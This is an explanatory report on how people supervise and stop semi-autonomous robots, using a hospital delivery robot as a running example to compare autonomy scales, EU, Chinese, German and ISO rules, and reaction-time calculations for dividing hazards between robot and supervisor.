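# Human supervision and emergency intervention for semi-autonomous robots

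## What it means to supervise a semi-autonomous robot

A semi-autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions within limits that people have set, while a person watches it and can step in. These robots carry goods through warehouses and hospitals and work beside people in factories. They need supervision because designers cannot foresee every situation a robot will meet, and because a heavy machine that moves among people can hurt them. To intervene effectively, the supervisor needs information about the robot and its surroundings, enough time to react, the authority to act, and a physical means of changing what the robot does.

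ISO 8373, the robotics vocabulary of the international standards body ISO (2021), defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with a degree of autonomy, and autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". Every robot therefore has some autonomy by definition, and the useful question is how much. According to a note in a draft of the ISO vocabulary, the degree of autonomy can be judged for a particular application by the quality of the robot's decisions and its independence. ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary for artificial intelligence, has a much stricter definition, quoted in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), under which an autonomous system can modify its intended domain of use or its goal without outside intervention, control or oversight. A robot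 that keeps to limits set by other people would not qualify, which is a fair reason to call it "semi-autonomous".

Autonomy in the looser sense also differs from ordinary factory automation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a welding robot. Engineers don't script its exact motor commands, because precise welding needs sensor feedback, but they design the workspace together with the robot so that little unexpected can happen. Autonomous robots have to operate under weaker assumptions about their surroundings. The layout of a welding cell provides much of the protection, but in a corridor that nobody has cleared, protection has to come from the robot's limits and the person watching it.

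### A hospital robot and its operating boundary

A hospital might use a mobile manipulator, in this case a wheeled robot with one arm, to deliver supplies. The robot collects dressings and infusion bags from a storeroom, drives to a ward and uses its arm to put them on a shelf. Cameras and a distance-measuring laser scanner cover the space around it, and sensors in the arm measure force. Its supervisor, whose job is to monitor it and intervene when needed, sits in another part of the building and sees the ward through the robot's cameras and on a map. Nurses, patients and visitors share the corridor with the robot. They are close enough to touch it and may notice things the cameras miss, but supervising it is not their job and most have no training for it.

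The operating boundary is the set of places, tasks, speeds, forces and conditions within which the robot may act by itself. For this robot, it might include the storeroom, two wards and the corridors between them, at no more than walking pace, with the arm still whenever somebody is within its reach. It might exclude the operating theatres, and any time when a fire alarm is sounding. Car engineers use a similar concept called the operational design domain. *Driving Automation Definitions* (ANSI, 2018) mentions geography, traffic, speed and roadways as possible limits, and its examples are a feature for freeway traffic jams and another for one neighbourhood in good weather. A robot with an arm also needs a limit on how hard it may press against something, which would be of little use for a car. Writing a limit down does not make the software obey it, so the AI models that control robots have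 to be tested to see whether they respect physical limits.

Monitoring means watching the robot, its surroundings and its task for signs of trouble. An intervention is any human act that changes what the robot is doing: pausing it, correcting it, taking over control or stopping it. Assigning a task, as when a ward clerk sends a hospital robot for more dressings, is not supervision, although the same person may do both. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a systematic review, counted a robot as fully autonomous even when people told it to fetch food or clean, because the robot still chose each action. The interview study *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* likewise describes delivery robots that take orders at intervals and work without human oversight in between.

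### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Gipiškis and colleagues distinguish three positions for the human. A person in the loop influences most or all of the system's decisions for as long as it operates. A person on the loop supervises the system, which can usually continue without her acting. A person out of the loop rarely or never monitors the system or intervenes.

With a hospital robot, a supervisor in the loop would approve each grasp and each turn into a new corridor. A supervisor on the loop would watch the camera images and stop the robot if it headed for a patient. A supervisor out of the loop might read a log at the end of the week.

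If the supervisor does nothing, a robot with a person in the loop stays where it is until it gets approval, while a robot with a person on the loop keeps going. Staying put is usually safe, though less so if the robot is blocking a fire exit. If an on-the-loop supervisor stops paying attention, the hospital loses its safeguard and may not find out, because an hour without interventions looks the same in the log whether she was watching closely or asleep. On-the-loop supervision is therefore the hardest kind to check, and it is also the normal arrangement for a semi-autonomous robot.

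The position can change during one trip. The hospital might want approval before the arm opens a medicine cabinet but only monitoring while the robot drives. "Human in the loop" on a product sheet therefore means little unless the reader knows which decisions it covers. Neither position alone amounts to what ethicists call meaningful human control, which also depends on authority and responsibility.

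### Three meanings of full perception

How much the supervisor has to watch for depends on what the robot perceives, and the claim that a robot "perceives its environment fully" is ambiguous. It may mean that the sensors cover all of the relevant space, with no part hidden, out of range or too dark. It may mean that the software correctly identifies and locates what the sensors pick up. Or it may mean that the robot takes account of what matters and correctly infers the consequences for the task and the people nearby.

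A robot can recognize an object without being able to decide what to do about it. *A survey of ontology-enabled processes for dependable robot autonomy* lists recognition and decision making as separate capabilities, and treats autonomy as a relationship between a system, a task and a context. What matters in a scene also depends on all three. A cable on the floor of a storeroom is a small nuisance, but if the cable powers a ventilator, unplugging it could endanger a patient.

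A robot's sensors can cover an area without its software recognising what is there. For example, a patient might have slipped and be sitting against the corridor wall with a grey blanket over her. The laser scanner measures the distance to her accurately and the cameras hold a clear picture, but the software labels her a laundry bag, so the robot passes with the few centimetres of clearance that its rules allow for laundry. A supervisor would probably recognise the patient at once from the camera image, but not from a map of labelled icons, which would show her as laundry.

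A robot can also be dangerous when it recognizes everything around it correctly. Suppose it identifies a bed, the patient in it, an infusion stand beside it and the thin tube that runs from the stand to the patient. The gap between the bed and the stand is wide enough for the robot, and the tube is light enough to push aside, so the robot drives through and pulls the needle out of the patient's arm. The software lacks the knowledge, which any hospital porter has, that the stand and the patient must stay together while the tube connects them.

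A robot's sensor coverage is seldom complete. Li (2019) observes in *Robotic Supervised Autonomy* that robotic touch sensing is far less precise than human touch and has far lower resolution, so a robot with cameras on every side may still measure poorly how hard its gripper is pressing. A remote supervisor has the same gaps because she can sense the ward only through the robot. She can sometimes make up for the robot's bad recognition or judgement if she sees the raw picture, but not for a signal that no sensor recorded.

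### What the autonomy scales leave to the person

Engineers usually express autonomy as a level on a scale from full human control to none. In *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) reviewed 500 papers and found that 238 used the word only as a label, while 235 defined it or implied a definition. In 178 papers, it meant the degree to which the robot runs without a human operator. They object that many models treat human and robot involvement as shares of a fixed total. Operators are typically kept busy both by a drone swarm, which does a great deal by itself, and by a remotely driven robot, which would sit idle without an operator. They propose replacing the single scale with six forms of autonomy. This matters for supervision because a more capable robot does not necessarily mean less work for the supervisor. It seems better to ask what each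 scale leaves the supervisor to do.

Five scales of autonomy are useful to compare. The most widely cited is Thomas Sheridan's, which has ten levels that divide decisions between a human and a computer. *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014) sets out levels for robots, from teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot remotely, to full autonomy. Li's scale has four levels of supervised autonomy. The car industry uses six levels, numbered 0 to 5, from SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). *A Survey* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) grades intelligent robots from IR-L0 to IR-L4 by their autonomy, the tasks and environments they can handle, and their social abilities.

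At the low end of these scales, the person makes the choices or controls the robot. At Sheridan's level 1, the person does everything. The computer offers all the options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion after the person approves it. At IR-L0, a cruder case, the robot follows a fixed program or a person operates it remotely.

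At higher levels of autonomy, the human supervisor monitors the robot. At Sheridan's level 6, the computer acts unless the supervisor vetoes the action within a limited time. In what Beer and colleagues call supervisory control, the robot does the whole task while a person monitors it continuously and can override it. Li calls for continuous supervision at both level 2 and level 3. Level 2 tasks follow simple rules and have results the robot can measure itself, as with grasping an object, while level 3 tasks are specialist work. In a Level 2 car, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, the driver has to monitor the road and be ready to take control at any time, with or without warning. Long and colleagues label IR-L1 "human supervised" and IR-L2 "human assisted", but they write that supervision remains essential at IR-L2, so the labels alone would mislead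 a buyer.

At some levels of autonomy, the supervisor doesn't have to watch constantly but must respond when asked. Li's level 4 robot consults an expert when it judges that it needs one. At SAE Level 3, the automated system does all of the driving while it is engaged, but the driver must respond when the car requests it. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces the term for this role, "fallback-ready user". Robot designers could well borrow the distinction in *Driving Automation Definitions* between a prompt to drive in order to maintain safety and a prompt to drive in order to reach the destination. If nobody answers when the hospital robot asks which of two shelves to use, the ward waits for its dressings, but it is dangerous if nobody answers when the robot asks for help while its arm is pinning a door against a wheelchair.

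At the highest levels of autonomy, the supervisor has little or nothing left to do. At Sheridan's level 7, the computer acts first and always informs her afterwards. At level 8 it informs her only if she asks, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At best, this lets her correct the next action. At level 10 the computer ignores her. Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* uses the older SAE wording, in which a Level 4 car performs the driving task even if the human does not respond properly to a request to intervene. IR-L4 covers independent operation in any environment with no human intervention.

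The same number can therefore stand for quite different duties.

| Scale | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan | Choose from all the options | Choose from a short list | Accept or reject one suggestion |
| Li | Watch continuously during simple tasks | Watch continuously during specialist tasks | Answer when the robot asks |
| SAE International | Watch the road and take control at any time | Take over when the car asks | None for safety, within the car's operating limits |
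| Long and colleagues | Supervise | Not spelled out ("conditional autonomy") | None |

Depending on the scale, a "level 4" hospital robot might suggest one action and wait, or it might need no human at all. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025), which also borrows from the car levels, still includes minimal human intervention at L4 and removes it only at L5. Accounts of the car levels themselves also differ. Li describes Level 3 cars as requiring constant human monitoring, whereas the SAE scheme requires it only through Level 2.

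A single autonomy rating also hides differences within one robot. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review that applies a ten-point scale to farm robots, separates four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting), each of which can have its own level. The hospital robot might gather information and pick its route by itself but still need approval to open a cabinet. *From Screens to Scenes* (2025), a survey of AI-driven healthcare robots that uses its own five-level scale, likewise notes that a system may, for example, be more advanced in perception than in its interaction with people.

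None of these scales measures whether the supervision works. The car standard (ISO/SAE, 2021) defines its levels by the role each party is expected to play, given the system's design, so a Level 2 car is still Level 2 when its driver is asleep. Sheridan's level 6 gives the human a limited time to veto an action but does not specify how long, so half a second and a full minute both qualify. Li's level 4 relies on the robot to detect that it needs an expert, and the hospital robot that mistook a patient for laundry would have detected no such need.

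A level is also a poor guide to what happens if the person fails to act. SAE International notes that vehicles at any level of driving automation may include crash avoidance features. Similarly, a hospital robot at any level may or may not have a protective stop, which its safety system triggers when someone comes too close. All five scales would give the same level to two hospitals that run the same model, even if one hospital's supervisor watches a single robot on live video and the other's watches a dozen on a map that refreshes every few seconds.

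## What laws and safety standards require

Unlike autonomy levels, some laws require that a robot's supervisor be given a camera view or a stop button. The most detailed one for robots is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which binds manufacturers who sell machines in the EU. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from a French occupational-safety organisation, the regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Only a few of the mandatory safety requirements in its Annex III concern supervision, but they are concrete enough for a buyer to check a robot against them.

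### The supervisor in the Machinery Regulation

EU machinery law defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which all its essential safety functions work without permanent interaction by an operator. The hospital robot that delivers dressings would probably qualify. Its supervisor uses a "supervisory function", a device for remote and "non permanent" surveillance that lets her receive information or alerts and give limited orders. A robot that avoids patients only because somebody is watching a screen would not meet the definition, since the safety functions have to work without constant supervision, with the supervisor as a backup.

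Section 3.2.4 of Annex III requires that the supervisor receive information giving a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning throughout the area where it travels and works. The information must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, "present or impending", that require them to intervene. An alert sent only after a robot arm has touched a patient would be too late to warn of an impending danger.

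The supervisory function may only let the supervisor stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. She could not use it to steer the gripper around an infusion stand. A hospital that wants her to drive the arm remotely needs a separate remote control, and when she uses it she is legally a driver rather than a supervisor. The European Union has other rules for remote control. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time.

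The three commands may work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and when the protective devices are operational. This makes sense for starting, because nobody should restart a robot in a corridor she cannot see. It is an odd condition for stopping, because read literally, it means a failed camera would disable the remote stop just when the supervisor has most reason to use it. Other requirements reduce the problem, since a lost connection must not lead to a hazardous situation and the emergency stop has to work in every operating mode. The sensible design is probably a robot that stops by itself when it can no longer show the supervisor its surroundings.

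The machine must not be able to operate when its supervisory function is inactive. This strict rule applies to the function rather than the person, and surveillance may be non-permanent, so a console switched on in an empty room might well satisfy it. Section 3.2.4 also sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise or how old a video image may be, and no minimum warning time for an alert.

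The robot would not send an alert about a patient it had mistaken for laundry. The requirement for an accurate view is more useful in this case, because it gives manufacturers a reason to send the camera picture as well as a map.

Several requirements protect people without relying on the supervisor. Under the European Union rules, autonomous mobile machinery must work in an enclosed zone surrounded by guards or protective devices, carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. A hospital cannot fence off a ward, so a robot working there needs the detection devices. The control system must perform its safety functions by itself even while carrying out a supervisor's order, so a mistaken "start" command should not make the robot hit someone. The manufacturer's instructions must specify the intended travel area, working areas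 and danger zones, which documents part of the operating boundary.

A general ergonomics rule also requires designers to avoid monitoring that needs lengthy concentration, which is a reason not to make a supervisor watch a screen for a whole shift.

### Emergency stops and self-changing behaviour

The European Union requires most machines to have at least one emergency stop device. It exempts portable hand-held and hand-guided machines, as well as machines in which the device would not reduce the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not enable the special measures the risk requires. The control must be easy to identify, see and reach. It must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks and, where necessary, trigger protective movements. The stop command must hold until someone deliberately releases the device,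 and releasing it must permit a restart without starting the machine. Manufacturers must use the emergency stop to back up other safeguards, not to replace them.

The section on stopping, which includes the emergency stop, does not apply to the travelling function of mobile machinery. It would cover the hospital robot's arm, but the wheels fall under separate braking requirements, which refer to a driver who slows and stops the machine with a main device. Those requirements suit a forklift better than a robot with nobody on board. A nurse who hits a red button will expect both the arm and the wheels to stop, and a manufacturer would be wise to build the robot that way even if the rules allow otherwise.

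The requirement to avoid "creating additional risks" is difficult for dynamically stable robots to meet, because they fall over if their motors lose power. In an ordinary stop, the machine must cut power to its motors once it has stopped. The European Union permits an operational stop that keeps the power on if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. A protective movement could presumably include sitting down, but Annex III does not specify which movement is safe for a humanoid with a patient at its feet.

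Further rules apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", meaning roughly that the software can change how the machine behaves. The control system must keep such a machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe. Machines of every kind must also block changes to their settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes during a learning phase. For example, the hospital robot may learn a better grip for infusion bags but not to pass dangerously close to patients. Where relevant, the machine should also communicate what it is going to do and why, in a form operators can understand.

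The manufacturer must enable recording of the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems and keep the data for a year. The data serves only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so this rule gives a hospital no right to use the data to study its own near misses. The Regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model that the manufacturer trained and froze before sale. Many robots will probably use such models.

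### Article 14 of the AI Act, clause by clause

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 is a more general provision on human oversight, covering AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The article's duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The organisation that uses the system (the hospital, in the running example) is the deployer.

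Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse, particularly risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are met. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. Providers can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a provider could build a stop command into a robot and leave the hospital that uses it to staff the operator console.

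Paragraph 4 lists what the people who oversee the system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Under clause (a), they must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. For example, if the manufacturer's tests have shown that the robot mistakes slumped people for laundry, the supervisor should know that before her first shift.

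Clause (b) requires that the supervisor be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. This looks like the weakest clause, because a paragraph in a manual arguably makes her aware, and knowing about a bias does not necessarily remove it. Clause (c) requires that she can interpret the output correctly with the tools available. A confidence score beside the label "laundry bag" would be such a tool, though it helps only if she knows how often the robot is wrong at that score.

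Under clause (d), she must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversal suits software that ranks job applicants better than it suits a robot. An employer can withdraw a ranking, but nobody can reverse a collision. Clause (e) is the most physical one. The supervisor must be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system through a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. As with the machinery rules, the hard part for a humanoid is working out what the safe state is. (Paragraph 5 adds a check by two people for certain biometric identification systems and will rarely concern robots.)

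Article 14 covers the supervisor's information and her means of intervening. Her authority comes mostly from Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time for her to react. A stop button could satisfy clause (e) of Article 14 even if the alert reached her half a second before the collision, unless a court or regulator reads a time requirement into the word "effectively" in paragraph 1 of that article.

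### Whether Article 14 reaches robots

Article 14 of the AI Act will not apply directly to most robots. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. (Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act.) When AI is high-risk because of its role in a Section B product, only a few articles of the Act apply, and Article 14 is not one of them. The Omnibus also changed when the obligations for high-risk AI start. They now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products under EU product-safety laws.

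The European Union says the reason is overlap between the two laws. In exchange, the European Commission must adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, that add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the section of the AI Act that contains Article 14 and must apply by 2 August 2028. From January 2027 until then, a manufacturer of supervised robots must meet the machinery requirements as they stand. EUROGIP says the stated aim is to reorganise the obligations without eliminating them, but cautions that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

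The Commission will have to reconcile Article 14 with section 3.2.4. Article 14 requires that a person can override the system's output, but section 3.2.4 allows a remote supervisor only to stop the machine, start it or move it to safety. One solution would be to have someone on site, or someone using a separate remote control, override the output. Another would be to loosen section 3.2.4.

Article 26 of the AI Act requires the hospital to pick a competent supervisor and give her authority, but it is not among the parts of the Act that the delegated acts must reflect. This duty is therefore not guaranteed to carry over to robots under machinery law. Older EU rules on work equipment require employers to train workers who use machines, but a trained supervisor may still lack permission to delay a delivery.

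Article 14 of the AI Act could still apply to some robots. The law on medical devices remains in Section A, so a surgical robot with high-risk AI would come under Article 14 in August 2028. A delivery robot whose software also recognises emotions could come under it in December 2027, because the Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use in its own right. Some robot software is not high-risk. The product route covers AI only if it is a safety component or the regulated product itself, and the product needs a third-party assessment. A program that only picks the order of deliveries might fall outside that route.

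If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of an AI system covered by Article 14 before the relevant date, the European Union lets it keep selling that model without meeting the new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

### China's proposals

Chinese ministries published two relevant documents within three days, and the one with less legal force contains more on human control. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) announced a public consultation on developing a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026) reports that the consultation ends on 9 December. AiSeek's *China’s humanoid-robot draft proposes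 one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026), an aggregator's summary, counts the ethics standard as one of nine in development, each on an 18-month cycle. If that is right and the cycle starts now, the standards would be ready around the middle of 2028.

The ethics proposal is mostly about emotional attachment. The ministry considers "the distortion of human-robot emotional bonds" a threat to dignity, according to *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026). Robots would have to identify themselves as robots, and users would have to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance. Each robot would carry a unique, tamper-proof identifier, which would at least help investigators establish which machine was involved in an accident. Global Times reports that the standard would define the responsibilities of developers, manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers.

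The only switch that the press reports describe turns off the robot's emotional mode with one touch, and Eastern Eye adds that it could be physical or digital. This is not an emergency stop, because a care robot with its emotional mode off can still drop the person it is lifting. The reports do not mention takeover or remote supervision, and they do not make clear whether any of the other eight standards covers physically stopping the robot.

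The other document is a set of ethics guidelines for the research and development of intelligent robots, which the Ministry of Science and Technology issued on 30 November. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), developers should establish mechanisms for manual intervention and transfer of control, so that people can suspend, adjust or terminate operations when necessary. These powers are wider than those the EU gives its remote supervisor, since "adjust" would include correcting a grasp. But in Xinhua's account, the guidelines do not specify who should hold these powers or how quickly an intervention must take effect.

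More detail may come from a draft plan that MIIT published in August, which proposes at least 100 key humanoid-robot standards by 2028, covering subjects such as safety governance and methods for grading capabilities, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Global Times cites an official forecast that more than 100,000 humanoids will be produced in 2026, so a large number will probably be in use before any mandatory standard takes effect.

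### What the ISO standards cover

Technical standards supply much of the detail that laws omit. ISO standards are voluntary, but EU law gives manufacturers a strong reason to follow some of them. If the European Commission has officially cited the European version of a standard, a product that conforms to it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. EUROGIP notes that no such standard on AI is available yet under the Machinery Regulation. Until one is, manufacturers may rely on standards cited under the AI Act.

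ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots, chiefly arms. Part 1 is for the robot's manufacturer and Part 2 is for the company that installs it in a factory cell or production line. The standard requires both an emergency stop and a protective stop. For people who program the robot from within its reach, it provides for a hand-held control with a switch that halts the robot if they let go or clench their hand in fright. The 2025 edition also includes ISO's previously separate guidance on people and robots sharing a workspace. For example, the robot may slow down and stop as someone approaches, or limit the force of any contact. These protections work whether or not a supervisor is paying attention. But the standard excludes service robots in places open to the public, so it would not cover a robot in a hospital corridor.

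ISO 13482 is more relevant to hospital wards. Its 2014 edition covers three kinds of personal care robots: mobile servants, robots that physically assist someone, and robots that carry people. It treats incorrect autonomous decisions as a separate hazard, which is relevant to a robot that drives between a patient and her infusion stand. It excludes medical devices and industrial robots. A robot that stocks shelves for nurses and never serves a patient directly fits neither standard well, and ISO has been revising ISO 13482 to cover service robots more broadly.

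ISO did not write either standard around robots that must keep moving their joints to stay upright. A factory arm that loses power can apply its brakes and hold still, but a two-legged robot falls, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button. ISO 25785-1, expected in 2028, is meant for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", on legs or wheels. It will need to define what counts as stopped for such a robot, which might be standing still under power, sitting, or lying on the floor. It will also need to set how far away people must be while the robot gets into that position. The choice of stop category, which determines whether and when the motors lose power, depends on what counts as stopped. Because the standard is for industrial robots, there may still be no suitable standard in 2028 for a humanoid in a care home.

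### Germany's technical supervisor

EU machinery law defines a supervisor but sets no duties or qualifications for the role, whereas Germany's law on driverless cars sets both. Under the Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, a car may drive without a driver in an approved operating area only if a natural person acts as its "technical supervision" (*Technische Aufsicht*). The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs the service, must ensure that someone fills this role.

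The Act gives the supervisor four duties. First, she must assess manoeuvres that the car proposes. For example, if a delivery van blocks the lane and the car could pass only by crossing a solid line, the car stops, proposes a manoeuvre and sends her the data she needs to judge it. She may release the car to carry it out if that would not endanger anyone. Second, she must deactivate the automated driving immediately when the car signals that this is necessary. Third, she must evaluate the car's signals about its own condition and take any safety measures that follow from them. Fourth, she must contact the passengers at once if the car has put itself into a "minimal risk condition", typically by stopping in the safest place it can reach with its hazard lights on.

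The manufacturer must ensure that the car alerts the supervisor early enough when it needs a decision from her. Unlike the AI Act, this law therefore addresses time, although it does not specify a number of seconds. The manufacturer must also ensure that the car refuses any manoeuvre she orders that would endanger people and goes to the minimal risk condition instead. The car must also go to that condition if the radio link fails.

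Germany's 2022 ordinance implementing the Act requires the supervisor to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree or a state-certified technician's diploma, and a driving licence for the class of vehicle. The manufacturer has to offer training.

German law does not require the supervisor to watch the road continuously. She responds when the car alerts her, which doesn't help if the car fails to detect the problem. Hospitals could adopt the supervisor's duties more readily than the required qualifications. An engineer may understand the robot's fault codes, but a nurse is more likely to notice immediately that a tube beside the bed is still attached to a patient.

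### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Legal force | Date | What the human must be able to do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding on manufacturers | Applies from 20 January 2027 | See what the machine is doing, receive alerts, stop or start it remotely, move it to a safe state | Time to react, machines per supervisor, whether anyone must be at the console |
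| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding for high-risk AI, but reaches machinery only through delegated acts | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028; delegated acts by 2 August 2028 | Understand and monitor the system, resist automation bias, interpret, override, stop | Time to react, the safe state for each type of robot |
| China, MIIT ethics standard | Proposal for a mandatory standard | Consultation to 9 December 2026 | Switch off the emotional mode | Physical stopping, takeover |
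| China, science ministry guidelines | Ethics guidelines | 30 November 2026 | Suspend, adjust or terminate operations, transfer control | Who intervenes and how quickly |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Voluntary | 2025 | Trigger an emergency stop, halt the robot from a hand-held control | Public places, robots that can fall over |
| ISO 13482 | Voluntary | 2014, under revision | Stop the robot | Robots that serve staff and not patients, robots that can fall over |
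| ISO 25785-1 | Voluntary, in preparation | Expected in 2028 | Not yet settled | Humanoids outside industry |
| German Road Traffic Act | Binding | 2021, with an ordinance of 2022 | Assess and release manoeuvres, deactivate the car, evaluate its condition, contact passengers | Cars per supervisor, how many seconds are enough |

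## Dividing hazards between the robot and the human

EU law does not set a reaction time for the supervisor, so manufacturers and hospitals have to work out for each hazard whether she can intervene in time. Depending on the hazard, she may have plenty of time or none.

### The time-budget method

To divide the hazards, designers can list them, estimate the time available to respond to each, and add up how long a human intervention takes. They then assign the supervisor only the hazards that allow that much time.

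The time budget runs from the first sign of a hazard to the last moment at which an intervention can still prevent harm. Within that time, the supervisor has to notice the sign, decide what to do and send a command, and the robot has to brake to a standstill. If the supervisor is already looking at the right camera image, she might need 0.8 seconds to notice the sign (including the video delay), 0.4 seconds to decide, and 0.3 seconds to press the button and transmit the command. Braking would then start after 1.5 seconds and, if it takes 0.3 seconds, the robot would stop after 1.8 seconds.

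These assumed figures are optimistic. A supervisor whose attention has lapsed or who is looking at another robot may need many seconds to react, so designers should plan for a slow reaction rather than an average one.

The table below applies the method to the hospital robot, assuming that the robot drives at 1.0 metre per second and people walk towards it at 1.6 metres per second. The gap between them therefore closes at 2.6 metres per second.

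| Hazard | Time budget | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper closes on a nurse's finger | About 0.1 s | The robot, through a limit on gripping force |
| A visitor steps out of a doorway 1 m ahead | 0.4 s | Neither in time, so the robot must already be driving slowly |
| A patient walks towards the robot from 3 m away | 1.2 s | The robot, through a protective stop |
| The robot heads for the gap between a bed and an infusion stand 6 m away | 6 s | The supervisor, if she is watching |
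| Someone asks the robot to open the medicine cabinet | No limit while the robot waits | The supervisor |

Neither the human nor the robot can reliably respond in time to the visitor in the doorway. A protective stop with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a braking time of 0.3 seconds uses all the available time. The remedy is to change the conditions, for example by slowing the robot near doors.

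Whoever handles a hazard must be able to recognise it as well as react in time. A hospital robot that mistakes a slumped patient for laundry could stop in time but will not, because it has not recognised the hazard. If it approaches her from five metres away, the supervisor has five seconds to recognise her on the camera image. If it comes around a corner and she is only a metre and a half away, the supervisor could recognise the danger but could not react in time. The hospital then has to redraw the operating boundary so that the robot keeps well clear of everything on the floor, including anything it classifies as laundry.

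People can also gain time to intervene by noticing an earlier sign of danger. A supervisor who sees an unsteady patient let go of the handrail may pause the robot before the patient has taken a step towards it. The robot's distance sensors would detect nothing unusual until the gap between them began to shrink.

### How much distance a human reaction costs

ISO's guidance on shared workspaces, published in 2016 as ISO/TS 15066 and now part of ISO 10218-2:2025, contains a formula for the distance a moving robot has to keep from a person. With constant speeds, the formula reads:

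S_p = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_p is the protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before it touches the person. The person approaches at speed v_h and the robot at speed v_r. T_r is the reaction time, from the moment the person comes too close until the robot starts to brake. T_s is the stopping time, from then until the robot stops, and S_s is the distance it travels while braking. C is the intrusion distance, how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z_d is the possible error in the person's measured position, and Z_r is the possible error in the robot's.

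The person keeps walking while the robot reacts and brakes, so the formula multiplies her speed by the sum of the two times. Suppose she walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot drives at 1.0 metres per second, stops in 0.3 seconds and covers 0.15 metres while braking. Suppose also that C, Z_d and Z_r add up to 0.2 metres.

| Part of the distance | Automatic reaction, 0.1 s | Human reaction, 1.5 s |
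|---|---|---|
| The person walks until the robot has stopped | 0.64 m | 2.88 m |
| The robot drives before it starts to brake | 0.10 m | 1.50 m |
| The robot brakes | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Margins (C, Z_d and Z_r) | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | about 1.1 m | about 4.7 m |

Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres. In a corridor two or three metres wide, a robot that had to stay 4.7 metres away from everybody would hardly move. Even if the robot slows to 0.3 metres per second, with the other values unchanged, the human reaction still requires about 3.7 metres, because most of that distance comes from the person's walking.

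ISO intends T_r to be the reaction time of a safety system. The right-hand column shows the consequences of relying on a supervisor instead, which isn't an option under the standard. The standard doesn't cover the hospital's robot, but the hospital can still use the formula because the physics is the same on a ward.

De Koning and colleagues argued in *Safety Science* in 2024 that supervisor intervention alone is not enough to make highly automated machinery safe. The extra 3.6 metres are one reason to agree with them. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey from Xspark AI's SparkLab and several universities, gives more reasons. Its framework has four layers: an AI model that proposes actions; a system of sensors, controllers and hardware that carries them out safely; evidence that justifies specific safety claims; and arrangements that keep those claims true after deployment.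 Human intervention belongs to the last layer, and it offers limited protection if problems are discovered too late or if operators lack information, time or authority.

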